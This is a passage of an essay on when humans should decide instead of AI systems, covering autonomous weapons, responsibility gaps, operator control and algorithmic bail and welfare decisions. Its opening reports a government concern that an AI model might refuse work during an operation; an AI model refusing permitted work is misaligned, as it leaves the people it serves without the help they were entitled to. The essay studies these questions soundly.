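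The Pentagon's own worry about reliability was that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. The appeals court found this reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei was worried about a system that attacks when it should not, so a test of reliability would have to measure both wrong attacks and refusals. Making a model more cautious may reduce wrong attacks while increasing refusals. The courts ruled on whether the government could exclude Anthropic, so they did not settle how reliable a model must be to control a weapon.

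The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance because of the dissent and the conflicting California ruling. On 20 November, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

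Meanwhile, the Pentagon had agreed by 1 May to use models and services from other suppliers, including xAI, Google and six more companies, in classified systems, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. One developer's limit, whether temporary or principled, restricts a customer only while the customer needs that developer.

### Arkin and the Red Cross

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that autonomous weapons might come to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. It might also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could follow. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten troops admitted mistreating civilians. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component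 that checks each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any attack that would violate them.

Arkin set the standard at doing better than human soldiers, not at perfection, and he did not claim that the robots of the time could meet it. He later supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards. In his view, leaving the decision to a human is a temporary limitation, and continuing to do so after machines do better would lead to more civilian deaths. The survey supports only part of this argument, because it shows that soldiers often fall short but not that a machine could tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a tool.

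The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees ethical limits on autonomous weapons that better technology would not remove. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), it argued that human agency should remain in decisions to use force, and it also appealed to responsibility and the dignity of the people targeted. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on autonomous weapons that target people. A manufacturer could avoid the first ban by making a weapon predictable, but a predictable weapon that targets people would still be banned.

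Suppose soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill 100 civilians and machines only 60. Arkin would have a strong case for using the machines. Someone who holds the ICRC's principle would have to accept 40 more deaths to uphold it, or argue that killing by machine wrongs people in a way that the number of deaths doesn't measure. Many opponents of autonomous weapons avoid this choice by adding that machines will never do better than soldiers. They may be right, but that is a prediction about performance that evidence could refute.

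Arkin's side also has a problem with evidence. Peacetime tests cannot reproduce an enemy who is trying to fool the machine, and a single flaw shared by thousands of drones could cause far more than 60 deaths in a day. The comparison may therefore remain uncertain for so long that Arkin and the ICRC recommend the same policy in practice, though they would still disagree about whether to keep funding the research.

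*Warfare* (2026) favours regulating autonomous weapons over a pre-emptive ban, partly because some countries refuse to support a ban. This reason concerns what diplomats can achieve, and it would apply whether or not machines should ever make such decisions.

### Mixed reasons and the wrong label

People often don't separate objections of principle from objections to current limitations, and surveys can struggle to tell them apart. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people in nine countries whether they agreed with three statements. One was that machines should "never" make life-and-death decisions without human control, which fits a principle well. Another was that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, but someone could agree with that because they expect these weapons to kill too many civilians, and change their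 mind if the weapons improved. To separate the two groups, a survey would have to ask what people would think of a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The paper acknowledges that its questions are less suited to measuring this conditional opposition.

People who agree that human judgement matters can still differ in the same way. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds that everyone in the weapons debate thinks human judgement matters, but some want control over the system so that they can assign responsibility, while others want only to preserve human intent. People also increasingly agree that humans can exercise this judgement before a system is deployed. Requiring human judgement therefore does not always mean requiring someone to approve each action.

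Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* argues that human oversight should remain even after systems become trustworthy, on the principle that someone must stand behind the decision. But much of its support comes from biased training methods and language models that invent references. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies AI in medical education, says that nobody should ever replace the human in decisions about trainees. He also cites "potential bias problems" as a reason not to let a tool decide alone who passes. A less biased tool would weaken only the second point.

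When a temporary reason for human review is presented as a principle, a deployer who believes that a human must always decide may never measure whether the operator helps, and may keep a review step that raises the number of errors from 100 to 159. If someone else then publishes the figures, the whole case for human decision-making can look discredited, including any part that never depended on accuracy.

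People may also present a principled objection as a temporary limitation, because "not yet" is easier to negotiate than "never". A minister who opposes automatic police deployments on principle may tell the vendor that the software is not accurate enough. If the vendor spends three years improving it and returns with good results, the minister has to find another flaw. Meanwhile, residents who took the human decision as a lasting promise may discover that it was conditional. When someone keeps changing the standard, it is useful to ask what result would change their mind. They may not be hiding a principle, since new tests can reveal new dangers.

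When both kinds of reason apply, it helps to record them separately. A mayor may want to approve every closure of a square because the sensors miss people and because an elected official should answer for restricting the public. Once the sensors work, only the second reason remains. The mayor might satisfy it by setting the threshold, authorising the system publicly and answering for its closures, without approving each one.

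### What each reason requires of a design

For a temporary limit, the deployer needs a performance test, an owner and a review date. A station operator might require human approval for every automatic closure until the system alone has made fewer harmful errors than the system and a human operator together, over a fixed number of staged and real surges. The test should cover the worst day as well as the average one, and include results for each group of people the decisions affect. The owner decides whether the system has passed, and should not be the vendor or a manager whose budget depends on the result. The owner must publish a decision on the review date and keep the limit in place if the evidence is missing.

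A date achieves little unless the deployer collects evidence from the start. The French camera trial had a date, but deployers seldom checked what the software had missed, so when the date came, the evaluators had too little evidence for a clear answer. The deployer should record the system's output before the operator acts, then the operator's decision, and later what turned out to be right. Otherwise it will know only how the system and the operator performed together, not whether the operator was helping. The owner also needs the power to bring review back if performance drops after an update.

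A principle needs no expiry date, but whoever adopts it should say why, because its aim determines what the operator has to do. If the aim is for a person to weigh the reasons for each action, a screen that allows ten seconds per case is not enough, however accurate the results. If the aim is to prevent any small group from controlling an armed force, the design needs several people with real power to refuse.

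They should also openly accept the drawbacks of human review. With the original rates and a system that errs 1 percent of the time, human review adds 59 errors per 10,000 decisions, as well as delay and salaries. A city council may find this acceptable in order to have a person decide when to clear a square. It should publish the figure and its reasons so that the people affected by the extra errors can dispute the choice.

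## The argument from responsibility: a machine cannot answer for what it does

A city council may accept extra errors because it wants somebody who can answer for clearing the square. The same reasoning applies to any serious action against people. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Serious action against people is acceptable only if others can fairly hold someone responsible for it.
2. Nobody can fairly hold a present-day AI system responsible.
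3. If a human operator makes the decision, others can fairly hold the operator responsible. If no operator makes it, they can fairly hold nobody responsible.
4. Therefore a human operator must make the decision.

People who use the argument usually leave out the third step. It assumes that an operator's decision is enough to make someone responsible and that nothing else would be. Philosophers have disputed both assumptions.

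The argument from responsibility passes the test for principled reasons, because even a system that hardly ever makes mistakes can't answer for the few it makes. The argument could still cease to apply if somebody built a machine that deserved praise and blame.

### The IBM page

The best-known version of the argument appears on a page that people usually attribute to a 1979 IBM training manual. According to the page, a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

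The attribution is plausible, but nobody can check it. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025) traces the image to a tweet from February 2017, which he believes was its first appearance online. Somebody had found the page among their father's work papers and said it came from internal training in 1979. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. On IBM's own website, Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025) credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), calls it a slide from a presentation. Even if the page is genuine, it doesn't show that IBM ever had such a policy.

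In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that the claim that computers can't be held accountable is wrong. He says companies watch computers more closely than they watch employees and can correct them far more invasively. He thinks people who repeat the claim really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer, and he sees punishment as only a means to an end.

If the aim is fewer bad decisions, he has a point. An engineer can correct a crowd model at a hundred stations overnight, whereas a hundred reprimanded operators may carry on as before. But someone who broke an arm in a needless evacuation may also want to know who thought the risk acceptable and why, and they won't learn that from a correction to the model.

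### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

The philosophical debate began with *The responsibility gap*, by the programmer Andreas Matthias (2004). He started from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If you burn your house down with a normal candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. You have control over a product because you know what it will do, either from its operating manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge.

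A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if everyone does their job properly. Matthias called cases like this "responsibility gaps".

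Matthias's argument is weaker for software that stays fixed in use, as the French crowd software did, because the deployer can test the exact version that will run. It still has some force because, as he pointed out, nobody can read what a neural network has learned and can only infer it from how the network responds to test inputs. A deployer may therefore know how a crowd model performed in 500 tests but not what it will do the first evening everyone brings an umbrella.

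Matthias briefly considered putting a human in charge. One of his examples was a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He wrote that having an expert check each diagnosis was the "trivial solution" but impossible, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available for each one.

This argument is too hasty. SNCF had people who could judge an alert, but it still had a use for software because they could not watch every camera. But Matthias also argued, more convincingly, that a person can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or handles too many variables too fast. An operator who sees only a density figure has too little information to supervise the software, even if she has plenty of time.

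Two decades later, Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, according to The Irish Times (2023). These companies are far removed from the operator who uses the system.

### Who stands trial for a robot's war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the responsibility gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an AI-directed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they don't justify the attack. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the bombing.

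The programmers are hard to hold responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, blaming them for what it does is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow thought a commanding officer can be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes only while the weapon is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire, for example, accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible when they do. But he thought that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for decisions she did not control.

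Sparrow argued that the machine can't be held responsible either, because it can't be punished. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that others would regret if the offender turned out to be innocent, and switching a robot off doesn't do that. A robot that could be punished in this way would be a moral person, and its army would have to mourn it like any other soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

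Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thought an army owes it even to its enemies to have someone take responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. He accepted that nobody can justly be blamed for some accidental deaths, but he objected to weapons that typically cause such deaths. By the same reasoning, one inexplicable false alert would not justify banning crowd software, but regular injuries that nobody can answer for would.

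Sparrow expected that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for some time, until faster combat forced people out of the decision. But he also described a fighter pilot who makes the final decision using a display on which AI turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. He left the question open, so although many people cite his paper in support of keeping a human in the loop, he did not assume that doing so is enough.

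### What the operator has to know and control

A deployer who puts an operator on the duty roster gives her what *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls role responsibility. This does not make her morally responsible, because moral responsibility depends on what she knew and what she could do.

The knowledge condition requires the operator to know the relevant facts about her action, or at least to have been able to find them out. Someone who could easily have looked at the camera picture and didn't bother cannot plead ignorance. The control condition requires that she could choose freely between suitable alternatives and that her choice affected what happened.

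A person does not always have to meet both conditions at the moment she acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extended these ideas to people who act through machines. Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" of weapons without agreeing on what it meant. The two philosophers argued that being in the loop isn't enough if the human's only task is to press a button when a light goes on. They also argued that making a real causal contribution isn't enough if the person can't understand what the system can do.

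They borrowed from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that you are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is your own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug doesn't respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may, but the reasons are somebody else's. If you knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you can't blame the coin, because you chose to decide that way.

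Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition they call tracking. The system, including the people who work with it, must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Their example is software that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore means checking what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as how often it has been right.

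The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. Programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the military will make the moral decisions, while commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone involved meant well.

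### An order to disperse a crowd

Suppose something knocks a camera out of position, so that software meant to measure crowd density in a square measures a packed café terrace instead. The next day, an operator gets an alert that density in the square has passed 5 people per square metre, when the square is actually half empty. Her camera picture has frozen, the stewards aren't answering the radio, and under her instructions she has one minute to respond. She orders the police to disperse the crowd. Several people fall on the steps as they leave, and one breaks a hip.

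She didn't know this and could not have found out in a minute. But she knew she couldn't check the alert, so she may be responsible for acting on it unchecked, even if she isn't responsible for the error. If nine in ten such alerts had been right in the past and a real crush can kill, her order may have been reasonable. If nobody had told her how often the alerts were right, she couldn't judge the risk she was taking. The deployer, who could have collected that figure and given it to her, is then a better candidate for blame.

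Her control was also partial. She could have kept the police from moving in by refusing, but she had no control over the information she needed to judge whether they should.

The arrangement fails the tracking condition. As long as the terrace was busy, the displaced camera would have produced the same alert and the operator would have given the same order, whether the square was full, half full or deserted. Her approval did not make the response more sensitive to the crowd, though it might have helped in other ways. For instance, she might have held back if she knew that roadworks had closed the main exit.

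The operator knew that people would blame her if the dispersal went wrong, but she did not understand how the software fails. The engineer who calibrated the software knew that a small movement of the camera could ruin the estimate, but he assumed that operators always look at the picture. If nobody else had both kinds of understanding, there is a gap in tracing even though a human made the decision.

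Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also look at what happened earlier. In their example, a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. If our operator saw the frozen picture when her shift began and said nothing, her responsibility traces to that silence. If she reported it and her manager told her to carry on and follow the alerts, it may trace to the manager. If the manager also understood how the software fails, the manager would meet the tracing condition despite not having made the decision that evening.

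The operator's decision is not enough to make her responsible for everything that follows from it, nor is it always necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a highly autonomous system could remain under meaningful human control without anyone approving each action, if it tracked the right reasons and somebody properly understood and took responsibility for its effects. They doubted that military commanders could do this at the time. A deployer could also make tracking easier by simplifying the system's surroundings, as in their example of a separate lane for self-driving cars that can't safely deal with cyclists.

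### Whether there is a gap at all

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the gap argument because he thinks it wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. In his view, superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also argues from the chain of command, in which several people can each be responsible for their part.

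This reply works particularly well for group decisions. Matthias anticipated part of it in a footnote, where he wrote that statistics about how well lifts perform don't guarantee against errors and so don't help to assign responsibility. That may be true when one executive is stranded, but the manager in the agency example was deciding about a whole group. She approved a threshold at which the system wrongly lists 4,950 honest claimants. She could not know which claimants would be on the list, but she knew there would be thousands and could have chosen a threshold that listed fewer. The error rate was therefore among the most important facts she needed.

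The case for holding the manager responsible is weaker when no test revealed the failure. If she and the vendor took little care over testing, they are responsible for that carelessness. If they took every reasonable precaution, the harm looks more like an ordinary accident. Matthias himself described a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay. He wrote that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost.

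The philosopher Peter Königs asks why similar cases involving AI should worry us more. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he challenges those who fear such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. The law has some experience of adapting this way. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong and has developed doctrines for holding them responsible.

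If responsibility can rest with managers and designers, the need for someone to be responsible does not mean that an operator must make each decision. One official, such as the mayor who sets the threshold for closing a square, could answer for all the software's results. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud quotes on IBM's website, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". This is a good reason to name the official in advance, but a much weaker reason to pick the operator, who may have the least influence over how the system works.

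John Danaher disputes the first premise instead. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some choices are wrong whichever option is taken, and that responsibility for them is a heavy burden. For example, if two crowds are dangerous and there is only one rescue team, the person who sends it to one crowd may feel burdened by the deaths in the other for the rest of her life, although she did nothing wrong. Danaher thinks it can be good to let a machine make some choices of this kind because nobody then has to bear that responsibility.

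This is humane, and it fits a few real emergencies. But a city that employs only one rescue team to save money could also call the result a tragic choice. Somebody would have to distinguish unavoidable dilemmas from those a larger budget would have prevented, and would be responsible for doing so honestly.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and asks whether people can close them by taking responsibility. He argues that people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, much as they can give consent by saying so. The head of a transport authority might announce, "I will answer for every closure this system orders", and would then owe passengers an explanation even for an error that was not her fault. Kiener rejects the idea that a commander could agree in advance to take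 blame and punishment for whatever her weapons do.

Kiener's proposal would give Sparrow's grieving relatives someone to ask for answers, but it would satisfy them less if they wanted someone who deserved punishment. It also depends on the person freely accepting responsibility. An operator who signs a statement of responsibility on her first day because she needs the job may not have taken on any responsibility. The head of the authority has more freedom to refuse and more power to change the system afterwards.

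### Giving operators reasons to disagree

Some deployers will still want the operator to be responsible, for example because nobody else can react to what happens on the night. They then have to make sure she can disagree with the system. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp tried to make the tracking and tracing framework easier for designers to apply. In *Design for operator contestability* (2025), he and Stefan Buijsman argued that designers have a duty to let operators contest a system's output. To do so, operators need access to reasons against the output, and the authority and mental capacity to act on those reasons.

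Veluwenkamp and Buijsman call such reasons defeaters, a term from the theory of knowledge. Some defeaters show that the output has poor support. For example, a message that the camera has moved since its last calibration gives the operator reason not to rely on the density figure, but no information about how full the square is. Other defeaters are evidence that the output is false, such as a steward's report that people have plenty of room.

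The operator in the square had neither kind, so although she had the formal power to refuse, she could only have guessed when to use it. A warning about the camera would not have helped if her instructions required her to obey every alert, or if managers disciplined operators whose refusals turned out badly.

Contestability also changes what she can fairly be blamed for. If the screen had shown a warning about the camera and she had been free to wait, her order to disperse the crowd would be much harder to excuse. A deployer that adds such warnings therefore gives its operators more responsibility as well as more help, and it should not add more than an operator can read in a minute.

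### The drone experiment

Helping an operator can also mean taking choices away from her. If the system detects that four of six possible measures are dangerous, disabling them may make people safer. But an operator left with only one option has little control. The deployer may have employed her so that someone would be responsible, and restricting her choices may weaken that reason for having her there.

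In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects operators' own sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after cleaning the data. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty, for instance because of bad weather. Ten seconds after a warning sound, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

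The researchers divided participants into four groups, which could select six, four, two or one of the actions. The others appeared in grey, supposedly because an AI had judged them unsafe. The AI was simulated and always left the correct action available. In the tenth flight, however, every action led to a crash, so each participant experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of successful choices in the first nine flights.

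People with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than people in each of the other groups. Their answers about causing the crash and understanding it followed the same pattern. The researchers found no significant difference in felt responsibility between the groups with two, four and six actions, or in ratings of the developer's responsibility between any of the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought the AI was, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

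The group with one action also chose more accurately and faster than the others. Having two or four actions instead of six brought no significant improvement. In this experiment, safety therefore improved only in the group whose sense of responsibility dropped. This gain is unsurprising because the one available action was always right in the first nine flights. If the AI had sometimes left only a wrong action, the same restriction could have caused crashes.

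Participants could also reject every action, so even those with one button nominally had a choice. They rarely did so: the results list 50 rejections in about 2,800 decisions, 22 of them in the group with one action, though the paper's discussion gives a total of 44. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting everything was a pseudo-choice because it could not get the drone out of trouble. An operator who may ignore an alert but has no other way to protect the crowd is in a similar position.

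The study measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they are. On the last flight, for example, no available action could have saved the drone, yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. They seem to have responded more to the appearance of choice than to any real control over the outcome. Professionals might react differently, since the participants were presumably not experienced drone operators and no real drone crashed.

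A deployer could keep operators feeling responsible by leaving two buttons on the screen, with no apparent loss of accuracy compared with six. Faas and colleagues warn against this, because choosing between pseudo-options does not make anyone responsible. It would also be cruel, since an operator could spend years blaming herself for injuries that neither button would have prevented.

Restricting her to one button can still be right if the system's choices are much safer than hers. But whoever disables the other five buttons has made most of the decision and should be the one to answer for it.

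## What the people affected are owed

Naming a person who will answer for a decision helps the people affected mainly after something has gone wrong. They may also have a claim on how an authority makes the decision, even when the decision is correct. Most arguments for such a claim began with the case of one person facing a judge or a caseworker, and they change when the decision is about a whole district.

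Suppose a police force has 20 patrols to divide between two equally large districts, the Docks and the Hill. Its software recommends sending 14 to the Docks and 6 to the Hill. Compared with an even split, it predicts 12 fewer robberies a year in the Docks and 6 more on the Hill. Each patrol stops about 200 people a year and finds nothing on 180 of them, so the plan also means 720 more fruitless stops in the Docks and 720 fewer on the Hill. A commander has to accept the plan or change it. Even if every prediction is right, she will make some people better off at the expense of others.

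### Cases the rule did not foresee

People who want human judgement alongside algorithms often assume, without saying so, that an authority should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can serve it. The argument holds only if people have a claim to individual justice and a system that learned from past cases can treat a new one only as an instance of a pattern. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees the same conflict in the courts, where the law's authority has rested on carefully evaluating the individual but predictive algorithms derive theirs from facts about populations.

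In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) is sceptical of such a right, but he takes seriously a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. In his retelling, an automated background check mistakenly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

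This is a good reason to check records, but it isn't really about individual justice, because the data were wrong and a cleaner database would have helped Taylor just as much. Individual justice matters when the data are right. Suppose a benefits agency refuses anyone with more than 10,000 euros in savings, and a claimant's account holds 12,000 that her neighbours collected for her son's wheelchair. The system applies the rule correctly, but a caseworker can see that nobody intended the limit to cover money like this.

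An engineer could answer that the agency only has to add an exemption for medical equipment. Huq argues more generally that designers can let an algorithm consider all the relevant information reasonably available, and that good human judgement relies on generalisations too. The caseworker, for example, may recognise the wheelchair money because she has seen such collections before. A defender of Binns can reply that somebody has to notice the unforeseen case before anyone can write the exemption, and that the next claimant's problem will be different. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2022, because language models can read a claimant's letter and discuss what a savings limit is for, although it is debatable whether that counts as judging the case on its merits.

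Legislators also often decide in advance which facts matter, as with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. If they wanted no exceptions to the savings limit, the caseworker should not make one. So individual justice is a reason for a human to decide only where the law leaves room for it. Even there, Binns sees it as difficult to combine with consistency and non-discrimination, and he warns of inequities if authorities apply human judgement unevenly. For example, a claimant who writes a persuasive letter may get an exception that an equally deserving neighbour never thinks to ask for.

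The commander can give a district something like individual justice by considering facts that were unavailable to the model. Perhaps recorded robberies in the Docks rose because a residents' association opened a phone line for reporting them. But when patrols have stopped a man three times this month on his way home from a night shift, only the officer who stops him can give him that kind of justice, because the commander has never heard of him.

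Huq's distinction between predicting and blaming supports the same conclusion. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he can reasonably believe that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past and sees it has a different kind of evidence, because her belief would have changed if the screen had been another colour. Statistics like his are good enough for predictions but a poor basis for punishment, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what people did won't deter them from doing it. Likewise, a high robbery rate is a sensible reason to send a patrol to a street, but it isn't evidence that a particular man there has robbed anyone.

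### Judgement by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) think one of the best reasons for keeping juries is that a juror might one day be a defendant. In their view, people in a democracy should be judged by others who could face the same kind of judgement, because this makes being judged a form of self-rule. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, but no court will ever try a machine, so a machine can't judge on these terms.

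They would keep some decisions human on principle, even if machines became better in every utilitarian sense. But a critic can ask what role-reversal is for. If its purpose is to make judges careful and restrained, and a machine turned out to be more so than any jury, it might not matter that the machine has nothing to fear from a trial.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) replies that role-reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could tell a system to shorten every tenth sentence, or the sentence of every defendant with a sick child, but the system would then be running a lottery or following a rule, not showing mercy. Huq objects that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it, and that it has become rare even in criminal justice.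 That is a fair objection to an individual right, but a society may still want courts that can show mercy without promising it to anyone.

The argument is weaker outside jury trials. A commander who lives on the Hill and drives to work will probably never be stopped in the Docks, so having a human decide doesn't by itself reverse any roles. A panel of residents drawn by lot from both districts would come much closer, since every member would have to live with the result. The point about mercy applies less well. When a guilty defendant is let off lightly, the main effect is that the state gives up some punishment, whereas sparing the Docks 720 stops also leaves its residents with 12 more robberies.

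### Dignity

Another objection to machine decisions is that they treat people as objects. On this view, authorities must respect every person's dignity, and letting a machine decide someone's fate fails to do so. Huq discusses a well-known 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court held that doing so would treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights.

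The ruling protected a group, since everyone on the plane would have died together. But the act violated dignity even though a human, the defence minister, would have ordered it. If dignity forbids an act altogether, it makes no difference who approves it. People who want a human to decide must also argue that an otherwise acceptable act becomes degrading when a machine decides on it.

Huq doubts this claim. He says "dignity" is too vague to settle much by itself, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different ways. He also thinks human decisions can be more humiliating than automated ones. In a crowded benefits office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank you in minutes, air your flaws in public and take a dislike to you, while a machine is at least impersonal. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't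 feel judged, and Huq suggests that an automated system might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma.

Huq may well be right about filling in the form, but a claimant who has been refused could still want to talk to a person about something the form left no room for. Huq suspects that this wish is little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. That may be true, but public services often spend money on people's preferences, and a preference can be worth paying for even if it isn't a right.

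In the Docks, dignity depends mostly on how officers treat the people they stop. The man on his way home will care whether the officer explains the stop and lets him go promptly. He is unlikely to feel more respected because a commander rather than a program chose 14 patrols. If the force treats everyone in the Docks as a suspect because of their address, that is just as insulting when a commander has signed the plan.

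### What a right to a human decision would cost

Huq concludes that none of the usual reasons supports a general right to a human decision. People choose the data, goal and settings of every system, so such a right would be empty unless it meant human review after the system has classified someone. That review can introduce more errors than it removes.

Huq's main example is a very simple algorithm, the US federal sentencing guidelines. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is weaker evidence against human discretion than it looks, because judges can disagree more without making more errors. If the guidelines were too harsh for some defendants, a judge who correctly gave them a lighter sentence would also have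 increased the disparity. Huq concedes that disparities alone don't prove that an arrangement is flawed, though he finds the racial ones hard to justify.

Huq considers a more modest right, under which only people whom the system has refused could ask for a human. This would help someone wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. But Huq expects that wealth, education and social class would better predict who appeals than whether the person had been wronged. Some appeals would come from people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whom the system rightly refused but who persuade the reviewer to reverse the decision. If one of them gets a benefit, somebody in greater need may go without. He would therefore rather audit and repair the whole system, and he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

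But Catherine Taylor needs somewhere to live before the next audit. Huq argues that a wrong result doesn't by itself show that the agency wronged her, just as courts accept some wrongful convictions when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison is limited, because a wrongly convicted person can appeal. An agency can both correct Taylor's file and fix the database, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help reveal faults in the system. His case is strongest where reviewers are scarce and time spent on appeals reduces the time left for testing.

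The best-known estimate of the harm from relying on human decisions comes from bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm trained on records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released before trial. The researchers estimated that following its predictions could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear. If judges had been jailing 250 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9 percent reduction would have lowered that to about 145.

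Estimating this was difficult because nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come to court. Judges may also have noticed something that wasn't in the records. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released more defendants than others, so the researchers started with the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record. The algorithm selected people from this group to jail, in addition to those already jailed, until it was jailing as many as a stricter judge, and the researchers compared the results. The two headline figures also required assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records.

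These simulations assumed that courts follow the algorithm, and real courts have gained less. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied Kentucky, which required judges to consider risk scores. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

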